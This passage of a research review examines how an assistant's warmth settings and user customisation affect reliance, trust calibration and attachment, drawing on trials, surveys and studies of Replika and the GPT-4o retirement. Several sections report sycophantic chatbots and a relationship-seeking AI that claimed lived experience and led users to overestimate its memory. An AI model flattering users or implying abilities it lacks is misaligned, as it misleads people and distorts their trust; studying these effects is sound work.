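The trial's reliance score averages people's agreement with two statements. The first was about wishing to discuss problems and decisions with the AI outside the daily conversations, which is closer to wanting than to reliance. The second was about having used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week. Neither depends on whether the AI was right, and the team didn't plant any wrong answers, so the 2.7-point increase could mean that people followed more good advice, more bad advice, or both.

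The topic of conversation made three times as much difference. People who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who talked about policy, yet they rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful. This looks like badly calibrated trust, but it may only reflect the wording of the questions, since talking about a sleep problem gives someone advice to act on that evening, which a debate about UK policy usually doesn't.

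People may readily follow an assistant's advice whatever its manner. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. Because people already follow so much of the advice, a warmth setting could do more harm by making the advice slightly worse than by making people slightly more trusting.

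Helpfulness ratings are the closest measure of perceived competence in Kirk's trial, and they hardly differed between the friendlier and colder AIs. Participants may have judged warmth and competence separately, liking the friendlier AI more without thinking it more useful. But the friendlier AI was also more sycophantic, so it may have deserved lower ratings. In a study by Bo and colleagues, students also rated a sycophantic chatbot about as helpful as the study's other chatbot, though it barely improved their programs.

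Each week, people in the trial rated whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, a question that had a right answer. Among participants whose AI had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version gave ratings 13.2 points higher. The friendly manner led people to credit the AI with an ability it didn't have, which is a failure of calibration in the strict sense. The manner may not have been the only cause, since an AI that claims lived experience might also have claimed to remember. A user who overestimates an assistant's memory may leave out necessary information, such as an allergy mentioned last week.

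The relationship-seeking AI also made AI assistants in general seem more conscious to people (11 points) and strengthened their belief that AI actually is conscious (4.9 points), although most still thought it wasn't. The change in that belief didn't appear after a single conversation. It could affect trust, because a person who thinks an assistant has feelings has more reason to take its kind words as evidence of good intentions. Kirk and colleagues didn't test that link. They did run weekly tasks in which the AI tried to influence people's views on moral dilemmas and their donations to charity, but they are reporting those results in a separate paper.

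### Voice, topic and time in a trial with OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive in tone and content. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

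For the same amount of daily use, both the engaging-voice and neutral-voice groups ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group, by about a tenth of a point or less on four- and five-point scales. Since the engaging-voice group did not finish the most dependent, a warmer manner does not always increase dependence. The voice groups' advantages disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. At high use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those using text.

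This doesn't contradict Kirk's trial as much as it seems to. Fang and colleagues changed how expressive the chatbot was, but didn't try to make it disclose things about itself or claim a life of its own. Text, the comparison condition, was more empathetic than either voice by an automated count, which classed 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so the analysis would have missed any effect that was complete by then.

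Besides being less warm, the neutral voice more often failed to offer support than the engaging voice did (12.6% of messages against 8.3%), and it more often lacked empathy. A setting that makes an assistant cooler could have the same side effect if its instruction doesn't distinguish friendly wording from attention to a user in difficulty.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more, even though the analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. People who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it, but the team measured both at the end, so dependence could equally well have led to the trust. Everyone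 used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what a month without one would have done.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to study whom people prefer to talk to about personal issues. Over the four weeks, preferences shifted from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Kirk and colleagues also found larger effects on reliance and the wish for future companionship when conversations were personal. For limiting attachment, what people talk about may matter at least as much as the warmth setting.

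### Trials from 2026

The friendlier AI in Kirk's trial was also more agreeable, so it would help to know what agreement does by itself. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. All three versions had the same instructions on tone. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one made people more inclined to turn to it for advice relative to friends and family, and slightly less satisfied with their real social life (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Agreement without extra warmth can therefore produce effects much like some of those Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking.

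In a separate experiment, 500 people exchanged three messages with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with; 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, unlike in Kirk's, the feeling of being understood kept growing. If that also happens with an AI people pick for themselves, using it for longer wouldn't by itself correct their choice.

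*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) included the kind of test that Kirk's trial lacks. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI for five days. Some had an AI that remembered earlier conversations, some had an AI that was given a profile of them from a survey, and some had neither. At the end, everyone had to give plausible new uses for a household item, believing that a bonus depended on it, while the AI offered some impossible suggestions.

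Neither form of personalisation made people accept more impossible suggestions. People whose AI had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and may not hold up. Accepting more good suggestions without accepting more bad ones is what better calibration would look like. Over the five days, all three groups felt increasingly close to the AI and rated it as more competent, so familiarity alone seems to raise people's opinion of an assistant. But the team ran the suggestion test only once, so they can't tell whether familiarity also made people less critical. Running the test at each of Kirk's five strengths of relationship-seeking, at the start and end of a month, would show whether relationship-seeking causes overreliance.

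Longer trials are rare, and the existing ones can't settle the question. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial among US college students, but it tested a whole well-being app rather than the manner of its chatbot. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week study of a WhatsApp exercise coach with three levels of empathy. Participants struggled to tell the levels apart and often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster with the empathetic version, and their step counts rose more on average with the versions that showed more empathy. If that were typical, people could set an assistant's warmth without noticing how it affected their reliance on it. But the study had only 13 participants, so its results are only a reason to investigate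 further.

### Assigned warmth and chosen warmth

Kirk and Fang both assigned the AI's manner, whereas a warmth setting lets users choose it. People may respond differently to something they have chosen. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. If the same holds for warmth, people who select More will enjoy it more than Kirk's participants did, and the appeal may take longer to fade.

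In those experiments, people were also more willing to choose the AI next time after talking to it, including those who had wanted a human. A month with a relationship-seeking AI also increased people's interest in AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. A user may therefore want to keep the warmth on More partly because they have already used that setting, and someone who has only used the default may prefer it for the same reason.

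## Studies of people who set a chatbot's personality themselves

In the experiments on warmth so far, researchers decided how warm the assistant was. Three studies from 2026 looked at people who set a chatbot's personality themselves. Many of these people trusted their chatbot, but none of the studies compared them with people who got the same chatbot without choosing it. Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, made a similar comparison using a program that predicted baseball scores. People who had chosen the program's settings followed more of its advice, whether it was good or bad.

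### Eight sliders and three conversations

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, each with five positions. The sliders set decency, engagement, profoundness, vibrancy, serviceability, subservience, neuroticism and instability, traits that other researchers had proposed to describe GPT-3's personality. There was no slider for warmth. Decency and vibrancy probably come closest, since one participant said that more decency turned the chatbot from "borderline rude" to "respectful", and another that more vibrancy made it "warmer". The software added the slider values to the model's prompt with every message, much as ChatGPT's warmth setting probably does.

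Each person had three short conversations with the chatbot, in random order. The information task was to talk through a stressful week before a deadline, and the emotional task was to discuss a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich. The third task, which the researchers call appraisal, was to work out how to lead a team with one idle member and another with strong, conflicting ideas. People set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then move one slider after each exchange.

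The researchers grouped people with similar settings. The table shows the largest groups at the end of the conversations and, for each group, the traits that averaged at least 3.5 out of 5.

| Task | Traits set high | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Information, largest group | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness | 46.7% |
| Information, next largest group | Serviceability only | 38.3% |
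| Emotional support | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency | 58.3% |
| Appraisal | Serviceability, decency | 58.3% |

All of these groups wanted a helpful chatbot and differed mostly in the manner they preferred. In the information task, nearly half of the participants ended up with a lively, considerate chatbot, while more than a third wanted very little personality, so no single default would have suited both groups. But the information task was a conversation about stress, so it doesn't show which settings people would choose when looking up a drug dose.

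People also adjusted the sliders differently in each task. In the information task, 63.3% kept experimenting, often turning traits up. In the emotional task, 63.3% moved sliders up and down in reaction to the chatbot's replies. In the appraisal task, 48.3% hardly changed their settings. The paper's discussion describes most people in the information task as steady, which contradicts its results. Across the tasks, people changed engagement and decency least, and neuroticism, subservience and instability most. They may have known from the start how courteous a chatbot they wanted, or used their one change per exchange to fix whatever annoyed them most.

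One participant found that a harsh chatbot "was affecting how I see my team and my ability to lead", and preferred a gentler one for that task. The students in the Clemson experiment were also less sure of themselves after rude feedback. More warmth could protect such users' trust in their own judgement, which matters when they decide whether the assistant is wrong.

### What the rise in trust shows

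Before the first conversation, people averaged 3.57 on a questionnaire about their trust in automated agents in general. Afterwards, they averaged 3.85 on nearly the same questions about this chatbot. The difference is about half a standard deviation and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute it to the chatbot's competence and humanlike qualities.

However, the two scores measure trust in different things. Someone who has little trust in chatbots generally may still give a high rating to one they have just enjoyed talking to. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, a capable model, and might have received the same score without the sliders. Every participant had the sliders, so the study can't separate their effect from that of a pleasant conversation.

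The evidence on humanness is even weaker. The abstract says that people saw the chatbot as "more anthropomorphic", but that claim rests mainly on written comments. Five people compared it to a close friend, and more than half described it as emotionally attuned, approachable or trustworthy. The researchers had no earlier measurement for comparison. A quarter of the participants said that moving the sliders made little difference.

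The study also included no deliberately wrong advice, and its tasks had no right answers. Without wrong advice or a group using a fixed personality, we can't tell whether the higher trust was better or worse calibrated. People may have learned how useful the chatbot was, or they may have overlooked its mistakes.

### Why people customise

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, surveyed people who had customised an assistant in their own lives. They recruited people with experience of "social AI", a term that covers ChatGPT as well as companion apps. Of the 1,071 who responded, 213 (about one in five) said they had customised one in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the question or seemed to have used AI to answer, which left 169 participants. Most had customised ChatGPT or another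 OpenAI product.

The participants explained in their own words why they had set a chatbot's personality, and the researchers sorted the answers into seven motives. Many participants gave more than one.

| Motive | Share of people |
|---|---|
| More useful and efficient practical help | 83% |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% |
| More trust and reliability | 24% |
| More pushback | 19% |
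| A more or less humanlike manner | 14% |
| Creativity or playfulness | 14% |
| An extension of oneself | 10% |

People who wanted companionship asked for empathy, warmth, patience and a non-judgemental tone. Others wanted humour, or an assistant that wrote and reasoned as they did. A few wanted less warmth, including one who made the assistant colder to feel "a bit more in control".

The people who wanted more reliability are the most relevant to calibration. They asked for accuracy, consistency, credible sources and an assistant that admitted when it didn't know something. Some hoped they would then need to check its answers less. One had told the assistant to "double check and triple check its answers with credible sources". Another reported "accuracy rates of over 90 percent".

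Skjuve and colleagues didn't test the assistants, so we don't know whether these people were right to trust them. Some of the extra trust was probably deserved, because an assistant that knows a user's job and goals can give more relevant answers. A request for sources also gives the user something to check. But an instruction to triple-check doesn't ensure that the model does so. Checking less makes sense only if the answers have become more accurate, and users can learn that only by still checking some of them.

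Other participants wanted the assistant to push back by correcting them, finding weak arguments and holding them to their goals, and several complained that the default was too agreeable. The researchers suggest that these participants' trust came more from honest criticism than from agreement. Such criticism could improve calibration if it is sound, but a model told to be harsh may also invent faults. One participant found recent models "awfully sycophantic" and "quite resistant" to instructions to stop. In the tests of 2026 models, however, a detailed prompt about holding a position greatly reduced sycophancy, so the wording of a request for pushback probably matters, and setting ChatGPT's warmth to Less does not make that request.

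Skjuve and colleagues interpret these choices as "AI individualism", in which people tailor an AI to themselves and use it for support they might otherwise seek from other people. They warn that this can create "pseudo-autonomy", a feeling of control over a system whose behaviour still depends largely on the company. Their evidence is people's recollections of every kind of customisation, so it can't show what warmth alone does to trust.

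### What children thought the settings did

People may also believe that a change in an assistant's manner makes it more truthful. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs among 115 children aged 8 to 18, who built 119 chatbots in workshops. The children wrote rules for their chatbots and set sliders for confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness. The confidence slider affected only how certain the chatbot sounded. Answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" at the lowest of its three levels and "The answer is" at the highest.

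| School level | Average confidence setting (1 to 3) | Average transparency setting (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger children made their chatbots sound more certain, while the oldest made theirs more open about their limits. Ozturk and colleagues suggest that younger children may take certainty as a sign of trustworthiness. But the age groups attended different workshops, and the researchers didn't interview the youngest children, so age may not explain the difference.

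Neither end of the confidence slider would help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that hedges everything attaches the same warning to a correct date as to an invented one. To improve calibration, it would have to hedge more when it was more likely to be wrong.

Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots that middle school students built were supposed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student who had built a deliberately wrong chatbot and a science chatbot called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". That view can be reasonable, because by Lee and See's definition a chatbot that reliably gives silly answers can deserve trust from someone who wants a game. The same standard would be dangerous for homework, or for a classmate who didn't know the chatbot's purpose.

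Another student understood that a chatbot can sound sure of itself when it is wrong, and set a deliberately wrong chatbot to high confidence for that effect. A high school student noticed that a chatbot with high confidence and assertiveness would not give up a wrong claim, but accepted a correction at the middle settings. Assertiveness controls how readily the chatbot gives way to the user, so a chatbot that is easier to correct when it is wrong is probably also easier to talk out of a right answer.

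A middle school student reported that errors fell "a lot" after adding a rule to double-check information. The student's evidence was that the chatbot's displayed reasoning mentioned double-checking. But the researchers had programmed the tool to replace some answers with false ones when a child's instructions were vague, and to stop once the instructions improved. A clearer rule could therefore have ended the planted errors even if the chatbot never checked anything. The student may have been right about this tool but learned something that doesn't hold for ordinary chatbots.

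### Ownership and control

Choosing a chatbot's personality could affect trust in several ways, most simply because people tend to value what they helped make. One of Skjuve's participants compared seeing the finished AI to watching one's children succeed. Several respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) felt that an assistant they had adapted was now "their AI", even though people adapt assistants in similar ways. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) proposes that correcting a model makes people feel invested in it, which helps them forgive its failures.

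Skjuve and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and colleagues (2024) that supports part of this. People who had customised a chatbot felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. Whether that forgiveness helps depends on why the assistant failed, as with the slow loss of trust in humanlike agents. But clicking "More" takes a second, so it should create less of a sense of ownership than weeks of rewriting instructions.

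To measure what people did with a program's advice, Solomon asked 168 people to predict the scores of 12 past baseball games after seeing the program's own predictions. Forty-nine of them could choose up to five statistics, such as home runs, for the program to emphasise in each game. Their choices didn't change the program's predictions, which Solomon had fixed in advance. Eight of those predictions matched the actual score and four had the wrong winner.

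The other 119 people could not choose their settings. Each saw the settings of the chooser whose opinions about baseball statistics were most like their own, and knew the settings came from an earlier user. The two groups therefore had the same mix of good and bad advice and very similar opinions of the settings.

| Measure | Choosers compared with people who had no choice |
|---|---|
| Picking the same winner as the program | 7 percentage points more often |
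| Closeness to the program's score (out of 20) | 1 point closer |
| Expected accuracy of the program | No detectable difference |
| Feeling of control over its accuracy (out of 7) | 2.3 points higher |
| Points earned in the game | No detectable difference |

The choosers followed more bad advice, the others rejected more good advice, and the two groups ended with similar scores. Similarly, people in the quiz with the warm chatbot seemed to become more willing to agree, but no better or worse at judging answers. In a later experiment with an exercise adviser, where the settings actually changed the recommendations, Solomon again found that choosers agreed more often than people who received recommendations of similar quality.

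The baseball result needs some caution because participants weren't randomly assigned to choose their settings. Solomon tested all the choosers first, since the second group needed their settings. Those settings also affected the program's reasoning, whereas a warmth setting would change its manner. Even so, this is the best evidence that choosing can increase reliance.

Kilburn and Jackson (2025) report in *Algorithm Aversion Persists* that letting people customise a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust in it. This is compatible with Solomon's finding, because the people in that study who got to choose followed the program more even though they didn't expect it to be more accurate. A questionnaire about trust could miss a change in behaviour like this.

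### Mistaking a style control for an accuracy control

In the baseball experiment, the people who chose which statistics the program supposedly used could reasonably have thought that their choices improved it. But they didn't expect better predictions than the other group did. People can therefore become more willing to follow advice without believing that their choices have made it more accurate.

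People in both groups did agree with a prediction more often when it fitted the settings, even if the prediction was poor. For example, they agreed more often when the program emphasised pitching and then favoured the team with the better pitcher. Solomon suggests that they mistook a program that worked as intended for one that worked well. A user who asks for a warm assistant and gets one might likewise take the warm tone as a sign that the assistant is working well. This is a guess, because the baseball settings seemed relevant to the answer in a way that tone doesn't.

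*The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 study of social media feeds, found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations. A chatbot user with the same habit might adjust a slider after a bad answer when they should doubt the answer.

Skjuve and colleagues cite *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) as showing that customisation increases trust in a chatbot and reduces worry about false answers. But the university customised the chatbot in that study, so the users' own choices can't explain how they felt about it.

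Users of a warmth setting could also make the opposite mistake and assume that it doesn't affect accuracy. OpenAI's description of the setting encourages this assumption, but tests of warm prompts found that some models became less accurate. A user who understands that warmth is a matter of style may see no reason to check answers more carefully after turning it up.

### People who want reassurance

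Users who choose more warmth may differ from those who don't. In Skjuve's survey, 40% of customisers wanted emotional support or companionship, about twice as many as wanted pushback. Kim, Xie and Yang, in a 2025 paper that Skjuve and colleagues cite, report that relational chatbots appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. If people who are often sad or anxious choose the warmest setting, it may harm the accuracy of the answers they get more than it would for other users, since sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models in the Oxford tests.

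These people might also gain the most from a kind tone. A user who would otherwise avoid asking about a symptom may be better off with a warm assistant that is slightly less accurate. People who ask for reassurance don't necessarily want false reassurance, and several of Skjuve's participants wanted friendliness and honesty from the same assistant.

Self-selection also makes usage records hard to interpret. If people who choose More already trusted chatbots more than other users did, OpenAI's records could show them accepting more wrong answers even if the setting had no effect on anyone. To separate the effect of the setting from that of prior trust, researchers would need to measure people's trust and preferred warmth before they use the setting.

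### Whether using a dial makes people more sceptical

There is a good argument that choosing warmth should make people less credulous, because someone who has just moved a control from Default to More knows that the setting produces the kind words. As one of Skjuve's participants put it, "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system".

An experiment with Google's Gemini gives this argument some support. In *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, Lee, Hua and Alayoubi had 194 people ask Gemini four controversial health questions, and randomly assigned them to customise its responses, choose whether to customise them, or not customise them. Customising made people feel more in control. People who felt more in control tended to rate Gemini as more credible, but also to have a stronger intention to check its answers. The researchers had expected greater credibility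 to reduce the intention to check, but it didn't.

This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't measure whether people with more control were better at spotting false answers. It's also easier to intend to check an answer than to do it. When Liao and Sundar offered people an optional checking button, fewer than half clicked it.

Ozturk and colleagues describe research by Druga and Ko in which children trained their own machine learning models. The children became more sceptical of what devices could do and gave more of the credit to human programmers. A warmth setting would probably have a weaker effect, because moving a slider teaches users far less about how a model works than training one does.

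People can still respond to a personality they know is artificial. One participant in Jayasiriwardene's study could see the chatbot as "a good buddy" while remaining aware that it was a machine. The reminder that the personality is artificial may also fade when people rarely adjust it. Participants in that study could move a slider after every reply, whereas a ChatGPT user may set warmth to "More" once and not open the menu again for months.

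### The missing experiment

Researchers could isolate the effect of choosing with a yoked design, in which each person who chooses a setting has a partner who receives the same setting without choosing it. If the choosers and their partners rely on the assistant differently, its warmth can't be the reason. None of the three studies from 2026 made this comparison. Solomon's experiment came close, but it tested the two groups at different times.

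The experiment could work as follows:

1. Everyone reads sample replies at the More, Default and Less settings and says which they prefer. They also answer questions about how much they trust chatbots.
2. The researchers pair people who have the same preference and similar trust. A coin toss decides which of the two operates the setting, and the other gets whatever that person chooses.
3. Both answer a series of questions, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer. The researchers fix in advance which answers are right and wrong, and vary only the wording to suit the setting.
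4. The researchers count how many right and wrong answers each person accepts, and repeat the test after a month of ordinary use.

Pairing by preference matters because people may respond well to getting the warmth they want, whether or not they chose it. Another group with randomly assigned warmth would show how much the wording matters by itself. Keeping the content of the answers the same would prevent the setting from changing the assistant's accuracy. That effect needs a separate test on the real product.

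| Choosers compared with their partners | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Accept more right and more wrong answers | Choosing makes people readier to agree, as in the baseball experiment |
| Accept more wrong answers but no more right ones | Choosing makes people worse at judging answers |
| Accept fewer right and fewer wrong answers | Using the control makes people discount the assistant generally |
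| Accept fewer wrong answers but as many right ones | Using the control improves calibration |
| No difference | Experiments with assigned warmth are a fair guide to chosen warmth |

The experiment would need about 440 people, only slightly more than took part in the flood barrier experiment. Suppose that choosing raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 57%, a difference of the size that Solomon found for agreement in general. If each person saw ten wrong answers, and each person's decisions were moderately correlated (0.2), about 220 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

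## Observations of companion apps and coding tools in use

In the experiments on warmth, people spent minutes or weeks using a chatbot that researchers gave them. People who use companion apps and coding tools in their own lives often have more at stake. They may have confided in the same chatbot for years, or be about to publish a program that an assistant wrote. Observing them shows what happens when a company changes the manner of a chatbot that people are attached to, though it can't isolate the effect of warmth as an experiment can. Programming is a useful comparison because a programmer can test some of what the assistant produces.

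### Two updates that users mourned

A companion app is a chatbot offered as a friend or partner. One of the best known is Luka's Replika. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in which De Freitas and colleagues examined what happens when a chatbot's personality changes. They analysed 54,861 posts from the Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and the 30 days after a major update to each. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and noted whether the writer expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

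In February 2023, Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from Replika after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adults in other countries lost the feature too, and some of them felt romantically rejected. ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025 reportedly made the assistant colder and less sycophantic.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
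| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Increase | 25 points | 13 points |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common on both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

Users didn't choose the date of either update, so the sudden change is good evidence that the updates caused the negative posts. It is weaker evidence of how many people were upset, because the team counted posts rather than people. If a forum has 1,000 posts in an ordinary month and 130 are negative, about 400 extra complaints would raise the negative share from 13% to 38%, even if nobody else felt differently. A few dozen angry people could write that many in a month. De Freitas also points out that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and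 expects them to react more strongly than the average person.

The mental health figures cover only posts that expressed loss, and they count words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", which aren't a diagnosis. A Harvard working paper on the Replika update looked at the whole forum, where the share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Talk of serious distress was therefore rare on the forum overall, but fairly common among those mourning. The Debrief reports that when other researchers directly asked people in relationships with chatbots about the change, almost all said it had hurt their well-being and their connection to the AI.

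The larger reaction on Replika's forum fits the app's focus on intimate relationships, but the two updates also differed in other ways. Luka gave its users no warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, and Replika's users lost an activity rather than a tone of voice. With only two updates, we can't tell which of these differences mattered. Neither update changed only warmth. A warmth setting would not have restored the activity Replika's users lost, and ChatGPT's users got an entirely new model.

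### What the GPT-4o protesters wanted back

The ChatGPT case bears more directly on a warmth setting, because the protests helped bring the setting about. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and about 6% did both. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) also includes posts in Japanese, so the reaction wasn't limited to English speakers.

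A user Lai quotes wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." This user accepted that GPT-5 might be more competent and still preferred the older model's manner. That preference is compatible with well-calibrated trust. People can know that a friendly doctor is slightly less expert than a brusque one and choose the friendly doctor anyway. Their trust would be miscalibrated if they came to believe that the friendly doctor was also the better diagnostician. Posts about missing GPT-4o rarely show whether a user only prefers the model's manner or also overestimates its competence.

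Other users complained mainly that OpenAI had decided for them. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights, but the study measured an association between the two kinds of language and can't establish cause. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, another 15% about how OpenAI had behaved and whether users could trust it, and 10% about users' rights and the governance of AI. The protesters evidently cared about who controlled the assistant as well as how it sounded.

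Many users described GPT-4o's successors as cold, robotic or soulless, but they may have been wrong about what had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, people who asked for GPT-4o's warmth may have missed something else, such as its readiness to agree, its familiar phrasing or the persona they had built with it. Setting warmth to "More" wouldn't necessarily restore any of these.

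OpenAI made GPT-4o available again within days. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company says this feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. With these changes in place, it permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Users protested again, partly because they found the newer model's personality comparatively cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

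By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure probably understates demand among those who had the choice, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying users and seems to have counted everyone. It also doesn't show how many of the people who moved on were satisfied with the warmth setting and how many had simply got used to the new model.

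### What a setting would protect

A warmth setting lets a company change its default tone without imposing the new one on everyone, which could benefit companion users considerably. Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes a researcher who read several years of posts on Replika's forum, where the developers' updates were a particularly emotional subject.

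The protection is incomplete because the setting is an instruction to a model that the company can still replace. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the date GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, 26 days after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models whose improved personality was supposed to make up for the loss of GPT-4o. A user who had set warmth to More kept the setting, but it now applied to a different model and may have produced a different tone.

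People strongly attached to a chatbot have found ways to preserve it. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on more than 41,000 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a survey of 43 people, and interviews. Its participants wrote instructions for how their companion should behave, and some moved it to another platform when an update changed it. A company that offered no warmth setting would therefore not prevent these relationships, but would limit them to people who are good at writing instructions.

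A setting might also make a change less upsetting by affecting how people understand it. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum post, summarises an MIT Media Lab study of posts from five communities of companion users. The users' distress depended less on the technical change than on what they thought had happened. Many saw the companion as separate from the company and the model behind it, which let them believe that the companion still existed somewhere. A user who has turned the warmth down has a simple explanation for the new tone and an easy way to reverse it. Whether this makes people less upset is untested.

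The habit of separating the companion from the company also matters for trust. A user who is furious with OpenAI for spoiling GPT-4o can distrust the company and still accept the companion's advice without question, even though the company's training largely determines how good that advice is. In Lee and See's terms, the user has inferred the companion's purpose from its kind words and kept that separate from any view of the people at the company, whose purposes are the real ones. A warmth setting could strengthen this separation, because a user who has adjusted a companion's manner has more reason to think of it as their own.

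The strongest argument against protecting users' attachment is that the attachment harms some people. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 posts that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. The researchers found patterns of emotional dependence like those in dysfunctional human relationships, and some users had told Replika secrets that they had told no one else. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI, users sometimes came to want the AI more while liking it less. A setting that keeps the assistant exactly as warm as before removes an occasion for these users to reconsider the attachment.

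But the Reddit study shows that an imposed change can serve the same person badly. De Freitas holds that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security, but that the danger is being left open to harm from what the company does next. Abruptly making a chatbot colder to stop people depending on it would cause that harm, and the evidence from the two updates doesn't suggest it would work for many of them. Some people campaigned for months to get the old model back.

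### Who is at risk, and what observation can show

Boles cites a recent poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Not all the people at risk use companion apps. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) compared highly engaged users of ChatGPT and Replika, and found that people in both groups moved between treating the chatbot as an assistant and as a companion, whatever the company had intended. A warmth setting in a general assistant will therefore reach some people who use it much as others use Replika.

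In *Tool or Companion?*, Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) review the effects of companionable chatbots and find some evidence that these chatbots can relieve loneliness and improve mood for a short time. They also list harms that researchers have reported in people with and without a diagnosis, including emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. Such reports establish that bad outcomes occur among users, but not how common they are, because that requires knowing how many similar people used the same chatbot without coming to harm.

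These observations also don't establish the direction of cause. As in the trial with OpenAI, lonely people may use chatbots more. An illness or a bereavement could also make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot at night. De Freitas makes a similar point about the grieving Reddit users, who may have had fewer offline friends to begin with. He suspects that such differences and the apps' design both contribute.

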